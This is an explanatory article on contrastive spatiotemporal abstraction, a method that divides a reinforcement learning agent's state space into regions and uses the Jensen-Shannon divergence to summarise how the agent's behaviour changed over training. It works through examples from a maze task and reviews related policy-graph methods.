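# Summarising how a reinforcement learning agent's behaviour changes during training with information-theoretic divergence

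## Learning agents and the record they leave

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error. The program, or agent, observes the state of its environment (the position of a marker in a maze, say) and takes an action. It then receives a reward, a number scoring that step, and the environment enters a new state. An episode is a run of steps from a starting point to an ending, such as reaching the exit or running out of time. The agent's rule for choosing actions is its policy. Training adjusts the policy over many episodes to increase the total reward.

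Training also leaves a record of every move from one state to the next, from the first episode to the last. Divergence-based methods use this record to summarise how the agent's behaviour changed. They divide the states into a few regions and the training run into a few periods, placing the boundaries so that behaviour differs as much as possible between periods, according to a measure from information theory. They then present the results in graphs, charts and short descriptions that a person can read. Bewley, Lawry and Richards (2022), of the University of Bristol, set out the central method, contrastive spatiotemporal abstraction (CSTA), in *Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction*.

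Such summaries are needed mostly in deep reinforcement learning, where the policy is a neural network. One of the agents that Bewley and colleagues trained had to steer a marker through a small maze. Its state was two coordinates, but its policy network had two hidden layers of 256 units each, with 65,536 weights between those layers alone. Nobody can read a strategy off these weights, let alone compare the weights at episode 200 with those at episode 600, but the marker's movements are much easier to follow.

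### From policies to Markov chains

The standard mathematical model of an agent's task is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a reward function and a dynamics function T(s'|s,a), which gives the probability of each next state s' when the agent takes action a in state s. "Markov" means that what comes next depends only on the present state and action. A policy π(a|s) gives the probability of each action in each state.

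Once the policy is fixed, the actions drop out of the description. To find the probability of moving from s to s', take each action in turn, multiply the probability that the agent chooses it by the probability that it leads to s', and add up the results:

P_i(s'|s) = Σ_a π_i(a|s) T(s'|s,a)

Here i is the number of the policy. The right-hand side depends only on the current state, so the states form a Markov chain, a process whose next state depends only on the current one.

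Suppose the agent stands at a gap in a wall. Pushing right takes it through nine times in ten, and pushing left never does. An untrained agent that picks each direction half the time gets through with probability 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. If training raises its probability of pushing right to 0.9, its chance of getting through rises to 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, even though the gap hasn't changed. As long as the environment stays fixed, any difference between two chains must come from a difference between the policies that produced them.

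The converse fails, because different policies can produce the same chain. In the maze, the environment cuts short any movement that would cross a wall, so an agent pressed against a wall stays put however hard it pushes. Two policies that differ only in how hard the agent pushes against a wall therefore produce identical chains.

Training repeatedly changes the policy, producing a sequence of policies π_1, ..., π_k and a corresponding sequence of chains P_1, ..., P_k. Many learning algorithms update the policy at every step, so the chain would change in the middle of an episode, and what the agent did next would depend partly on what it had just learned. Bewley and colleagues avoided this by altering their algorithm, soft actor-critic, to make all its updates on the last step of each episode. To compensate for the rarer updates, they ran as many batches of training data through the networks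 as the episode had steps. They also added a state that the agent enters when an episode terminates, so that endings count as moves too.

In the maze, this gave 750 episodes and therefore 750 chains, each observed for at most 200 transitions (pairs of successive states). That is not much data on any single chain. But policies usually change little from one episode to the next, so it is reasonable to pool neighbouring episodes into a time window and treat behaviour within the window as constant.

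### What a learning curve leaves out

Researchers usually present a training run as a learning curve, which plots reward per episode against the number of episodes so far. They usually smooth the curve; Bewley and colleagues average over the ten episodes on either side of each point. The curve indicates whether the agent improved, roughly when, and whether its performance has settled, but it gives little information about what the agent was doing.

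In the paper's maze, agents that behave differently can earn the same return. An agent earns +100 for entering a goal region, −100 for entering a penalty region just below it, and nothing for any other step. An episode ends when the agent enters either region, or after 200 steps. An agent that stays in the bottom-left corner until time runs out in every episode averages zero. So does one that crosses the maze every time and enters the goal in half of its episodes and the penalty region in the other half. Two agents that reach the goal both score +100, even if one takes 80 steps and the other takes 190.

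Even a more detailed reward can give different behaviours the same total. In the second task that Bewley and colleagues used, the agent lands a craft on a pad between two flags. Most of the reward at each step is the change in a potential, which rises as the craft gets closer to the pad, slows down and becomes more upright. There is also a small penalty for using the engines. Over a whole flight, the intermediate potentials cancel, so the changes add up to the final potential minus the initial one. Two flights that begin and end alike, with the same engine penalty and landing bonus, therefore earn the same total even if one drifts in from the left and the other from the right.

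A summary of behaviour has to show where the agent goes next from a given state and how that changed over training. CSTA shows both with one small table of probabilities per time window. Each entry gives the chance of moving from one region of the state space, called an abstract state, to another. Many other explanation techniques deal with a single moment. A saliency map, for instance, highlights the parts of the input that most affected one decision. Other techniques pick out informative demonstrations for a person to watch, and the viewer then has to work out what is typical about them.

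### Working from the record alone

CSTA's only data is a list of entries (i, s, s'), where i is the number of the policy, s is a state, and s' is the state that followed it. An entry from the maze might be (212, (4.1, 5.0), (4.3, 5.2)), meaning that under policy 212 the marker moved a little up and to the right. The list contains no actions, rewards, network weights, or description of the learning algorithm.

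Researchers call a method of this kind model-agnostic because it makes no assumptions about the system that produced the data. *TripleTree*, an earlier method by two of the same researchers, also treats trained agents as black boxes. An outside evaluator could apply CSTA to an agent whose developer will release logs but not the network. The number i could also label several finished agents, or versions of one agent trained with different settings, instead of points in time. The part of the method that divides the state space would run in the same way.

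A log of states cannot distinguish two policies whose actions have the same effect, as with the agent pushing against the wall. It also omits rewards, so the learning curve is needed to show whether a new behaviour increased reward. Bewley and colleagues propose adding action and reward information to the state as an extension.

The method also depends heavily on state variables that people can interpret. The maze has two and the landing task has eight, including position, speed and angle. An agent that plays a video game from the screen receives thousands of pixels instead, and a region defined by the brightness of a single pixel would not explain the agent's behaviour.

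### Explanation by contrast

There are many ways to divide even a small maze into regions, so the method needs a principle for choosing among them. Bewley and colleagues take theirs from the theory of explanation. They cite Hesslow, Lipton and Van Fraassen for the view that people explain an event by contrasting it with an alternative case, and Miller for bringing the view into computer science. *Explainable AI* (2017), a paper urging AI researchers to learn from the social sciences, gives the standard form of a why-question as "Why P rather than Q?", where P is the fact and Q is a foil, the case the questioner expected. The questioner often leaves Q unstated.

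Contrastive questions are often easier to answer. If an agent reaches the goal in episode 700, a full explanation would cover the reward function, the network, the starting position and every update since training began. But if the question is why it reached the goal in episode 700 after failing in episode 100, the answer may simply be that it now turns right after passing the upper wall. The answer might be quite different with episode 500 as the foil, since the agent may have mastered the turn by then and improved in some other way.

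Other researchers have applied the same idea to a single pair of policies. *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) distinguishes a complete explanation, which describes what the agent does in every state, from a contrastive one, which assumes the user already knows some other policy. Wherever the two policies agree, the contrastive explanation refers the user to the known one. The known policy might be what the user would have done without the agent. In CSTA, the policies used for comparison are the agent's own from other stages of training, so nobody has to supply one.

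Bewley and colleagues build summaries on the rule that a shared description of several things is useful to the extent that it preserves the differences between them and drops the rest. A boundary between two regions is worth keeping if it helps distinguish early behaviour from late behaviour, and adds nothing if the agent behaved the same way on both sides of it throughout training. They measure the difference with the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero when the distributions being compared are equal.

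A habit that the agent had throughout training contributes nothing to the divergence, so the summary may omit it even if it is important. The summary is also limited in explaining why behaviour changed. The philosophers were discussing the causes of events, whereas a table of transition probabilities records what differed and when. Bewley and colleagues would like a global summary to answer the question of why, among others, but a log without rewards or updates cannot do so by itself. A developer can use it to find which episodes to examine for the cause.

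### Earlier transition graphs

CSTA is part of a wider effort to explain an agent's policy as a whole. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) sorts this work into four approaches, including visual analysis, policies designed to be readable, and policy summaries. Graphs with groups of states as nodes and the moves between them as arrows were well established by 2022.

In *Graying the black box*, Zahavy, Baram and Mannor (2016) modelled the behaviour of agents trained to play Atari games. They recorded the activity of the last hidden layer of each agent's network, 512 numbers for each of 120,000 game states, and projected it onto a two-dimensional map. They then grouped nearby points into 15 to 25 clusters and estimated how often the agent moved from one cluster to another. For Breakout, in which the player bounces a ball against a wall of bricks, the clusters matched a recognisable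 strategy of digging a tunnel through the left side of the wall, then keeping the ball above the bricks for as long as possible. A companion paper, *Visualizing Dynamics* (Ben Zrihem, Zahavy and Mannor, 2016), draws such a model as a directed graph on top of the map.

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, needed less access, but still required the policy and its value function, which estimates future reward from each state. Their algorithm groups states by the action the policy takes in them, then keeps splitting the groups on whichever feature most affects the estimated value. It can use transitions saved during training, but discards any in which the agent acted differently from how the finished policy would act, so that the resulting graph reflects only the finished policy. CSTA keeps those transitions because a summary of change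 depends on them.

The closest precedent in terms of data is Davoodi and Komeili (2021), *Feature-Based Interpretable Reinforcement Learning based on State-Transition Models*, whose method also needs only a log of state transitions from training. They merged about 600,000 recorded steps of a simulated two-legged walker into a graph of about 150,000 nodes. But they aimed to explain risk by finding which features of the current state bring the walker closer to a fall. To do this, they pooled the whole log into one model of the environment, which discarded the information about which policy produced each step.

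In *CAPS*, McCalmon, Le and colleagues (2022) aimed to make the graph readable. They collect fewer than 500 steps from a finished agent and cluster the states with a decision tree, using the agent's value estimates as well as its states and actions. They then label each node with short phrases that the user supplies, such as "the car is moving fast". Liu, McCalmon and colleagues (2023) later extended the work in *A novel policy-graph approach with natural language and counterfactual abstractions*. In the *CAPS* user study, people given these graphs identified the agent's state and next action correctly 80 per cent of the time, against 10 per cent with the next best method. This is encouraging evidence that people can use a small, labelled graph of one policy. Comparing several graphs from different stages of training is harder, and Bewley and colleagues report no user study of it.

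All these graphs describe either one policy or the environment in general. Bewley and colleagues say their work is the first of its type to handle several policies, or a policy that changes. This is true of graphs over abstract states, but an earlier method also compared policies. As Davoodi and Komeili describe, van der Waa and colleagues used a learned transition model to compare the predicted outcomes of an agent's policy with those of a policy the user proposed. That method explains particular choices and requires the user to know what to ask about, whereas CSTA searches the whole training history for contrasts.

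*Summarising and Comparing Agent Dynamics with Contrastive Spatiotemporal Abstraction* appeared in January 2022 and was part of the explainable-AI workshop at the International Joint Conference on Artificial Intelligence in Vienna that July. Bewley developed the same line of research in his doctoral thesis at Bristol, *Tree Models for Interpretable Agents*, and received the degree in January 2024. All the methods in the thesis are based on trees, models that divide a space by a series of simple rules. Bewley uses them to uncover changes during learning and, in the second half, to represent the reward. The remaining work he lists includes thorough user evaluations in real-world settings and better algorithms for learning the trees.

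## Measuring how much behaviour differs between stages of training

CSTA starts from a log of raw states. In a maze with continuous coordinates, the agent almost never returns to exactly the same point, so nearly every move between exact points would have a count of one. Bewley and colleagues therefore group the states into regions and count the moves between regions. They summarise these counts with the Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD), a single number that is larger when the stages of training are easier to tell apart. A stage can be a single policy or a time window.

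### Counting moves between regions

The regions, or abstract states, partition the state space, so each state belongs to exactly one region. The calculation is the same for any partition, however it was produced.

With k stages and m regions, the counts fill an array of k × m × m whole numbers:

N[i,x,x'] = the number of log entries (i, s, s') in which s lies in region x and s' lies in region x'

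In one entry, the marker moved from (4.1, 5.0) to (4.3, 5.2) under policy 212. If one region covers both points, the entry adds one to policy 212's count of moves from that region to itself. The count does not record the exact length or direction of the move.

Bewley and colleagues turn the counts into probabilities in two ways. Dividing each count by the total number of transitions in stage i gives the joint transition distribution J_i, which is the share of all transitions that go from x to x'. Dividing each count by the number of transitions in stage i that start in x gives the conditional transition distribution P_i, which is the probability that an agent in x will be in x' next.

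For example, suppose an agent moves between two regions, A and B, and we record 100 transitions early in training and 100 late in training. The early agent makes 40 moves from A to A, 10 from A to B, 10 from B to A and 40 from B to B. The late agent makes 10 of each of the first three kinds of move and 70 from B to B.

| Move | Early, joint | Early, conditional | Late, joint | Late, conditional |
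|---|---|---|---|---|
| A to A | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| A to B | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| B to A | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.125 |
| B to B | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.875 |

When the agent is in A, its chance of leaving on any one step rises from 0.2 in the early stage to 0.5 in the late stage. The joint probability of moving from A to B is still 0.1 in both stages because the late agent spends much less time in A.

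The conditional table defines a Markov chain over the regions, which may be small enough for a person to understand as a whole. However, Bewley and colleagues use the joint distribution to measure the difference between stages. One practical advantage is that it is always defined. If the agent never enters a region during some stage, that region's row of counts sums to zero, so its conditional probabilities are undefined, but its joint probabilities are zero.

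### Recording how episodes end

The extra state for endings, which Bewley and colleagues label "te" (episode termination), adds one row and one column to the array. An episode that visits A, A, B and B and then stops adds one move each from A to A, A to B, B to B and B to "te". No moves leave "te", so its row stays empty. The joint distribution therefore describes what the agent does before an episode ends. For a task that never ends, it would describe the agent's long-run behaviour.

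Every kind of ending leads to the same terminal state. In the maze, an agent moves to "te" whether it reaches the goal, enters the penalty region or runs out of time, so only the region it moved from can distinguish the three outcomes. Running out of time also fits the Markov assumption poorly, because it depends on how many steps have passed, and the maze's state contains only the marker's position. An agent in a corner at step 20 therefore has the same state as one in that corner at step 199, although only the second is about to stop.

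Endings also carry little weight in the joint distribution, because each episode has only one. In an episode of 200 transitions, the final one accounts for 0.5 per cent. If every episode from the early stage ended in one region and every episode from the late stage ended in another, those final transitions would contribute only 0.005 bits to the divergence, with equal weights on the two stages (bits are explained below). In practice, a change of outcome usually comes with many changes earlier in the episode, and the measure mostly reflects those.

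### Entropy and the Jensen-Shannon divergence

The divergence is built from entropy, which measures how unpredictable a random draw is. For a distribution p over outcomes z, the entropy is

H(p) = −Σ_z p(z) log₂ p(z)

An outcome with probability zero adds nothing to the entropy. Entropy is measured in bits when the logarithms are base 2. A fair coin has an entropy of one bit, and a coin that always lands heads has an entropy of zero. Using natural logarithms would multiply every figure by about 0.69 but would not change how the figures compare.

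In the example, a transition drawn at random from the early stage has an entropy of 1.722 bits. For the late stage, the entropy is only 1.357 bits, because 70 per cent of the transitions are from B to B and the next one drawn is often easy to guess.

Now suppose that someone mixes the two stages in equal parts and draws a transition from the mixture. The four moves have probabilities 0.25, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.55, which gives an entropy of 1.639 bits. The average entropy of the separate stages is 1.539 bits. The difference, about 0.099 bits, is the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the stages. In general, for k stages with prior weights ρ_1, ..., ρ_k that add up to one,

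JSD(J_1, ..., J_k | ρ) = H(Σ_i ρ_i J_i) − Σ_i ρ_i H(J_i)

A draw from a mixture of distributions is never more predictable than draws from the separate distributions are on average, so the JSD is never negative. It is zero when all the distributions with positive weight are equal, because the mixture is then the same as each of them.

Grosse, Bernaola-Galvan and colleagues (2002), in *Analysis of symbolic sequences using the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, interpreted the JSD in three ways, using physics, information theory and statistics. Ré and Azad (2014), in *Generalization of Entropy Based Divergence Measures for Symbolic Sequence Analysis*, explain the physical interpretation using vessels that each hold a blend of gases. The JSD corresponds to the entropy gained when the contents of the vessels mix, which is zero if every vessel holds the same blend. The information-theoretic interpretation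 matters most for CSTA, and Bewley and colleagues reach it through a guessing problem.

### Guessing the stage from a single transition

Suppose a person sees one transition between regions and has to say which stage of training it came from. Before seeing it, the person gives stage i the probability ρ_i. Afterwards, Bayes' rule gives

Pr(i | x,x') = ρ_i J_i(x,x') / Σ_j ρ_j J_j(x,x')

The numerator is the probability that stage i was chosen and then produced this transition. The denominator sums this probability over all stages. In the example, a move from A to A is four times as common in the early stage as in the late stage, so observing one raises the probability of the early stage from 0.5 to 0.8. A move from B to B raises the probability of the late stage to 0.64. Moves between the regions are equally common in both stages, so they leave the probabilities at 0.5.

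Bewley and colleagues score these beliefs by the logarithm of the probability given to the correct stage. A perfect score is zero, reached when the person is certain and right. Someone who has just seen a move from A to A scores −0.32 if the stage was early, and −2.32 if it was late. To find the expected score, average over all stages and transitions, each weighted by how often it occurs:

E[log Pr(i | x,x')] = Σ_i ρ_i Σ_x,x' J_i(x,x') log [ρ_i J_i(x,x') / Σ_j ρ_j J_j(x,x')]

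The logarithm of the fraction splits into three parts: log ρ_i, plus log J_i(x,x'), minus the logarithm of the mixture in the bottom line. The first part averages to −H(ρ), because the joint probabilities within each stage add up to one. The second averages to −Σ_i ρ_i H(J_i), and the third to the entropy of the mixture, H(Σ_i ρ_i J_i). The last two together are the JSD, so

E[log Pr(i | x,x')] = JSD − H(ρ)

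A person who sees no transition can only use the prior weights, and has an expected score of −H(ρ). The JSD is therefore the improvement in expected score from seeing one transition. In the example, the score rises from −1 to −0.901, so the JSD is 0.099 bits. Information theorists call this the mutual information between the stage and the transition, which is the amount that knowing one reduces uncertainty about the other.

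The formula also shows that the JSD cannot exceed H(ρ), because the logarithm of a probability is never positive and so the expected score cannot exceed zero. The JSD reaches this limit only if no two stages share a transition, so that every transition can be matched to its stage with certainty. The limit is one bit for two equally weighted stages and would be about 9.6 bits for 750 equally weighted policies. The JSD also cannot exceed the entropy of the mixture, since a draw cannot provide more information about its stage than it contains in total. A small set of regions may therefore keep the divergence well below 9.6 bits.

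This derivation connects the measure to explanation by contrast. For a fixed set of stages and fixed prior weights, H(ρ) is the same for every partition. A higher JSD therefore means that the partition's regions make it easier to identify which stage a transition came from. Bewley and colleagues choose regions that give a high JSD, with a penalty for having too many.

### How large is 0.099 bits?

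The divergence in the example is a tenth of the maximum, and it measures how much a single transition reveals about the stage it came from. A person who saw one transition and named the more probable stage, tossing a coin when the two were equally probable, would be right 65 per cent of the time, compared with half the time without seeing a transition.

Evidence also builds up over many transitions. Richter, Ben-Ari and colleagues (2026), in *Sample complexity bounds for the Jensen-Shannon divergence*, worked out how many independent draws are enough to identify which of two equally likely distributions produced them. If d is the JSD in bits and ε is the acceptable error rate, a sufficient number is

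n = ln(1/ε) / (d ln 2)

For the example and an error rate of 5 per cent, that gives 44 transitions. This assumes that the person uses the best method, which adds up the strength of the evidence from every transition. If the person instead guessed the stage separately for each transition and then took a majority vote, the second bound would require about 600 transitions to guarantee the same error rate. This bound grows with 1/d². Both figures are large enough to guarantee the error rate, but fewer transitions may be enough.

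However, an agent's transitions are not independent. Each one begins where the previous one ended, so an agent that stays in B for 44 steps provides much less evidence than 44 independent draws would. The bounds give a rough sense of the size of a divergence, but a developer can't use them to decide how many steps to log.

The value also depends on how the regions are drawn. Merging regions can never increase the JSD, because it belongs to a family of measures that Richter and colleagues note cannot rise when outcomes are grouped together. If A and B became one region, every move in the example would be from that region to itself, and the JSD would be zero. A low value may therefore mean that behaviour hardly changed or that the region boundaries hide the change.

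### Why not use the Kullback-Leibler divergence?

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence is an older and very common way to compare two distributions. It averages the logarithm of the ratio between them:

KL(p, q) = Σ_z p(z) log₂ [p(z) / q(z)]

It has two drawbacks here, both of which *Monoparametric family of metrics derived from classical Jensen-Shannon divergence* (Osán, Bussandri and Lamberti, 2017) points out. The first is that it depends on the order of the distributions. In the example, it is 0.477 bits from early to late and 0.365 bits from late to early. The second, more serious drawback is that it is infinite when an outcome with positive probability under p has zero probability under q, because the ratio then involves division by zero.

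Suppose the late agent stops moving from A to A, so that its joint probabilities become 0, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8. The KL divergence from early to late is now infinite, while in the other direction it is exactly 0.8 bits. The JSD rises from 0.099 to 0.249 bits, a reasonable increase when one kind of move disappears.

Such gaps would be frequent in the maze data. With 12 regions there are 156 possible moves, including endings, but one episode provides at most 200 transitions, most of them along a single path. For almost any two episodes, some move would appear in one but not the other, and the resulting infinite values would make it impossible to rank the partitions. A common remedy is to add a small amount to every count, but the result then depends on the amount.

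The JSD avoids the problem because it is a weighted average of KL divergences from each stage to the mixture of all stages:

JSD = Σ_i ρ_i KL(J_i, Σ_j ρ_j J_j)

The mixture includes every transition that occurs in any stage with positive weight, so no ratio has a zero denominator. In the example, the KL divergence to the mixture is 0.087 bits for the early stage and 0.111 bits for the late one, and their average is the 0.099 bits given earlier. The same formula works for any number of stages, without choosing one as the reference.

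Adding these divergences together can be misleading. For example, an agent might always stay in A in the first stage, stay in A for half its episodes and in B for the other half in the second, and always stay in B in the third. With equal weights on the two distributions in each pair, the JSD between neighbouring stages is 0.311 bits. The JSD between the first and third stages is 1 bit, which is more than the 0.622 bits of the two steps combined. Osán and colleagues explain that the square root of the two-distribution JSD behaves like a distance, so its value between two distributions is never more than the sum of their distances to a third. Here the square roots are 0.558 for each step, or 1.116 in total, and 1 for the whole change.

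The JSD does not depend on how far apart the regions are, so moving the agent's usual destination to a neighbouring region counts as much as moving it across the maze. A Wasserstein distance would take this distance into account.

### Where the agent goes and what it does next

The joint distribution combines two kinds of information: how often the agent is in each region, and where it goes from there. A change in either increases the JSD. Bewley and colleagues report the total, but the chain rule of information theory can separate the two parts:

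I(stage; x,x') = I(stage; x) + I(stage; x' | x)

Here I stands for mutual information. The first term on the right measures how much the current region reveals about the stage, so it captures changes in visitation. The second measures how much more the next region reveals about the stage once the current region is known. The CSTA paper does not split its objective this way, but the underlying identity is standard. Federici, Tomioka and Forré (2021), in *An Information-theoretic Approach to Distribution Shifts*, use it to compare a model's training data with its test data. They call the first term covariate shift, a change in which inputs appear, and the second concept shift, a change in the output for a given input.

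In the example, the early agent starts half of its moves in each region, while the late agent starts 20 per cent in A and 80 per cent in B. The JSD between these two visitation distributions is 0.073 bits. The remaining 0.026 bits come from the change in what the agent does next. Most of this, 0.022 bits, comes from A, where the chance of leaving rose from 0.2 to 0.5. Region B adds about 0.005 bits.

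So almost three-quarters of the divergence comes from where the agent goes, even though the cause of the change lies in its moves. If these two chains run for a long time, their conditional probabilities determine how much time the agent spends in each region. The late agent is usually in B because it leaves A more readily and B less readily. The split therefore shows which feature of the data makes the stages distinguishable, not what caused them to differ.

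The balance between visitation and the next move depends heavily on how far the agent moves in one step. Suppose the agent in the example changes region ten times less often, so that during training its chance of leaving A on any step rises from 0.02 to 0.05 and its chance of leaving B falls from 0.02 to 0.0125. The time spent in each region is the same as in the original example, so visitation still contributes 0.073 bits. But the next move now contributes only 0.002 bits, so visitation accounts for 97 per cent of the total, even though the relative change in the agent's habits is the same in both versions.

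The maze is closer to this second version. It is 10 units wide and has 12 regions, and the marker can move at most 0.25 units in each direction per step, so most moves probably begin and end in the same region. Knowing the next region then adds little to knowing the current one. Visitation probably dominates the objective there, though only a calculation from the actual counts could show by how much.

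Suppose an agent learns to pass through a gap in a wall, then spends most of its time in an area it used to reach rarely. Its decisions in that area may not have changed. A boundary around the area would still raise the JSD a great deal, because being there is strong evidence of a late stage of training. A boundary around the gap might raise it less, even though the important decision changed there, if the agent passes through in a few steps. A developer who used the summary to find where the agent learned something new could therefore look in the wrong place.

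Counting visitation is also useful because people would want to know if an agent began to spend its time in a dangerous part of the state space, whichever decision took it there. The second term can miss such a change. If the agent visits a region in only one stage, its moves from there can't be compared with those from another stage, so the region adds nothing to that term.

Comparing visitation alone would miss other changes. If the late agent in the example had joint probabilities of 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, it would split its time equally between the regions, just like the early agent. But it would switch regions on four steps out of five, whereas the early agent switches on one in five. The JSD would be 0.278 bits, all of it due to the difference in the agents' next moves.

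Ré and Azad tested the second part without the first on DNA. They joined 10,000-letter stretches from two different bacteria and estimated the location of the join as the point with the greatest divergence between the DNA to its left and right. With single-letter frequencies, which correspond to visitation, the average error for *E. coli* joined to *Y. pestis* was 3,400 letters, compared with 5,000 for a point chosen at random. When they used the probabilities of each letter given the three before it, the error fell to 1,959. These probabilities also gave smaller errors for the other two pairs of bacteria. The result shows that a change in the probabilities of what comes next can reveal a boundary that is hard to find from overall frequencies, though the size of the improvement may not carry over to agents, because CSTA's tables look back only one step.

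The second part also limits prediction. A result from Federici and colleagues implies that if this part is above zero, no single table of next-region probabilities can predict both stages perfectly. In the example, the errors for the two stages, measured by KL divergence, must add up to at least 0.053 bits, twice the 0.026 bits found above. If only visitation changes, there is no such minimum error, because one table can be correct for both stages.

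Anyone who has the count array can calculate both parts without more data. Reporting them separately would show readers of a summary whether the agent mainly went to different places or behaved differently in the same places. One could also choose regions using only the second part, or weight the two parts differently, but Bewley and colleagues test only the joint objective.

### How much each stage should count

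Bewley and colleagues describe the prior weights ρ as the level of interest in each chain, and the user may set them to suit the task. For instance, someone investigating a failure near the end of training could give more weight to episodes from that period. In both of their experiments, however, Bewley and colleagues make the weights proportional to the number of transitions recorded under each policy.

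With this choice, every transition in the log counts equally. The mixture is the table of frequencies for the whole log, and the guessing problem is to name the stage of a transition drawn at random from the log. Giving each episode the same weight would mean drawing an episode first and then a transition from it. A transition from a short episode would then count for more than one from a long episode, even though a short episode gives a rougher estimate of how its policy behaves.

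Ré and Azad use the same rule for DNA, weighting each stretch by its length, and report that earlier work found it the most suitable choice for such sequences. The rule also gives the JSD a statistical interpretation. If the transitions are treated as independent draws, the JSD multiplied by the number of transitions is the increase in log-likelihood from fitting a separate table to each stage instead of one table to the whole log. For the 200 transitions in the example, the increase is about 20 bits, so the separate tables make the data roughly a million times more probable. Separate tables always fit at least as well as a single one, so some improvement is expected even if the behaviour hasn't changed.

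The drawback is that long episodes count for more, and an episode's length often depends on how well the agent is doing. In the maze, an agent that fails to find the goal may use all 200 steps, while a trained agent might get there in 50, so the failed episode gets four times the weight. If 300 early episodes last 200 steps each and 450 later ones last 50 each, the early ones make up 40 per cent of the episodes but receive 73 per cent of the weight.

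Weighting the early and late stages of the example by 0.8 and 0.2 would reduce the JSD from 0.099 to 0.060 bits. The maximum possible JSD would also fall, from 1 bit to 0.722 bits, because someone who knew only the weights could guess "early" and be right 80% of the time. Across a whole training run, this weighting makes the placement of boundaries depend more on differences among long, unsuccessful episodes and less on small improvements between policies that both reach the goal quickly.

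The bias can run in the opposite direction in other tasks, such as the landing task, where episodes can last up to 400 steps but an agent that crashes early produces a short one. Bewley and colleagues examine one early crash that ended after 66 steps, and a successful late episode in which the craft touched down at about step 164. Weighting by transitions would give the late episode more than twice the influence of the early one. A developer could check whether this affects the summary by rerunning the method with equal weights for all episodes and comparing the boundaries.

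## Dividing the state space into regions

The Jensen-Shannon divergence (JSD) gives a score to any partition of the state space, but even a small maze has far too many partitions to score them all. CSA, the first half of CSTA, builds a single partition instead. Starting with the whole state space, it repeatedly cuts one piece in two, each time making the cut that raises the JSD most.

### The maze

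The maze is a square 10 units wide, and the agent's state is its horizontal position x and vertical position y. The agent must get around two horizontal walls, at y = 3 and y = 7. The goal fills the top right-hand corner, where x is at least 8 and y is at least 7. The penalty region lies directly below it, between y = 3 and y = 7. Over 750 episodes, the agent learned to reach the goal while avoiding the walls.

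The maze is a convenient test because anyone can check the cuts against a map that the algorithm did not have. Bewley and colleagues treated each episode as a separate stage of training.

### Choosing a cut

CSA starts with one region that covers the whole state space. A candidate cut splits a region in two, separating the states whose value on a state dimension d is below a threshold c from the rest. In the maze, each cut is a horizontal or vertical line across one rectangle. The thresholds come from a finite list. For the maze, Bewley and colleagues placed them every 0.1 units along both axes. For the landing task, they used percentiles of the recorded values, which puts more thresholds where there are more data.

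To test a candidate, CSA divides the region's transitions between the two new parts. Suppose a cut splits region B in the earlier two-region example into B1, which is next to A, and B2, which lies beyond B1. Every move between A and B now starts or ends in B1. The early agent's 40 moves inside B consist of 20 within B1, 10 within B2 and 5 in each direction between them. The late agent's 70 consist of 10 within B1, 50 within B2 and 5 in each direction between them.

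The new counts show that the late agent spends much more of its time deep inside B, and the JSD rises by 0.087 bits. CSA then subtracts a fixed penalty α for the extra region:

gain = JSD after the cut − JSD before the cut − α

With a penalty of 0.05 bits, the gain is 0.037 bits, so CSA would make this cut unless another had a larger gain. If the two agents had divided each kind of move between B1 and B2 in the same proportions, the JSD would have stayed the same and the gain would have been −0.05. The complete algorithm is short:

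```
regions = { the whole state space }
repeat:
    for each region x, dimension d and threshold c inside x:
        share out the transitions of x between the two sides of c
        gain(x, d, c) = JSD after - JSD before - α
    find the cut with the largest gain
    if that gain is zero or less: stop
    replace x with the two new regions
```

CSA must retest every region in each round, including regions that the last cut did not change. A move from x to y involves both regions, so cutting y can reveal that agents leaving x went to different parts of y at different stages. That changes the value of a cut in x. In an ordinary decision tree, the value of splitting one branch does not depend on how the others are split.

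### How the work grows

With m regions, D dimensions and C thresholds per dimension, each round tests at most m × D × C cuts. The maze has 99 thresholds inside the square on each axis, so the first round tests 198 cuts. Reaching 12 regions takes 11 rounds, and a twelfth round finds no cut with a positive gain. The total is at most 198 × (1 + 2 + ... + 12) = 15,444 tests. The true number is lower because a threshold can only split regions it passes through.

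Each test also takes longer as the number of regions grows. A cut in x affects only moves that start or end in x, but after the cut there are about 4m kinds of such moves, and CSA needs the probability of each one at each of the k stages. The total work to reach M regions grows roughly as k × D × C × M³, so it doubles with twice as many dimensions but increases about eightfold with twice as many regions.

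Bewley and colleagues also avoid recounting all the transitions for every threshold. Their program moves the threshold across a region in order and updates the counts only for transitions with an endpoint that the threshold has just passed. Testing 99 thresholds then takes about as much counting as one or two full recounts.

### Where the cuts fell

CSA made its first cut in the maze at y = 3.0 and its third at y = 7, exactly along the two walls. The JSD had sharp peaks there, so thresholds slightly above or below would have scored clearly worse. Bewley and colleagues conclude that the agent's changing ability to pass each wall was a major source of difference between the policies. With α = 0.05, CSA stopped at 12 regions. They find similarly intuitive reasons for other cuts, such as those that form a region around a turn the agent had to learn.

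The match shows that CSA can recover real structure from positions alone. It is weaker evidence that the agent's behaviour *changed* at the walls, because each stage was a single episode. If an agent never learned, rarely got past a wall, and started some episodes above it and others below, most of its episodes would take place entirely on one side. A cut along the wall would then distinguish the episodes very well, even though the agent's policy never changed. Running CSA on a log from a fixed-policy agent would show how much of the peak comes from this effect. Grouping neighbouring episodes before making the cuts, which CSTA allows, should reduce the effect.

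The maze is also an easy case because its walls are horizontal and lie exactly on the grid of thresholds, so a single cut can follow each one.

### Why extra regions need a penalty

Cutting a region can never lower the JSD, so without a penalty, CSA would keep cutting until it ran out of thresholds. With fine enough thresholds, almost every recorded point would have its own region, and almost every transition would occur in only one episode. The JSD would then be close to its maximum, but the partition would be as hard to read as the original log.

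With the penalty, CSA maximises JSD − α(m − 1) rather than the JSD alone, so α is the smallest increase in the JSD that justifies another region. Each of the 11 cuts in the maze must therefore have raised the JSD by more than 0.05, which puts the final JSD above 0.55. The penalty has to be in the same units as the divergence, so a value of 0.05 with natural logarithms corresponds to 0.072 bits.

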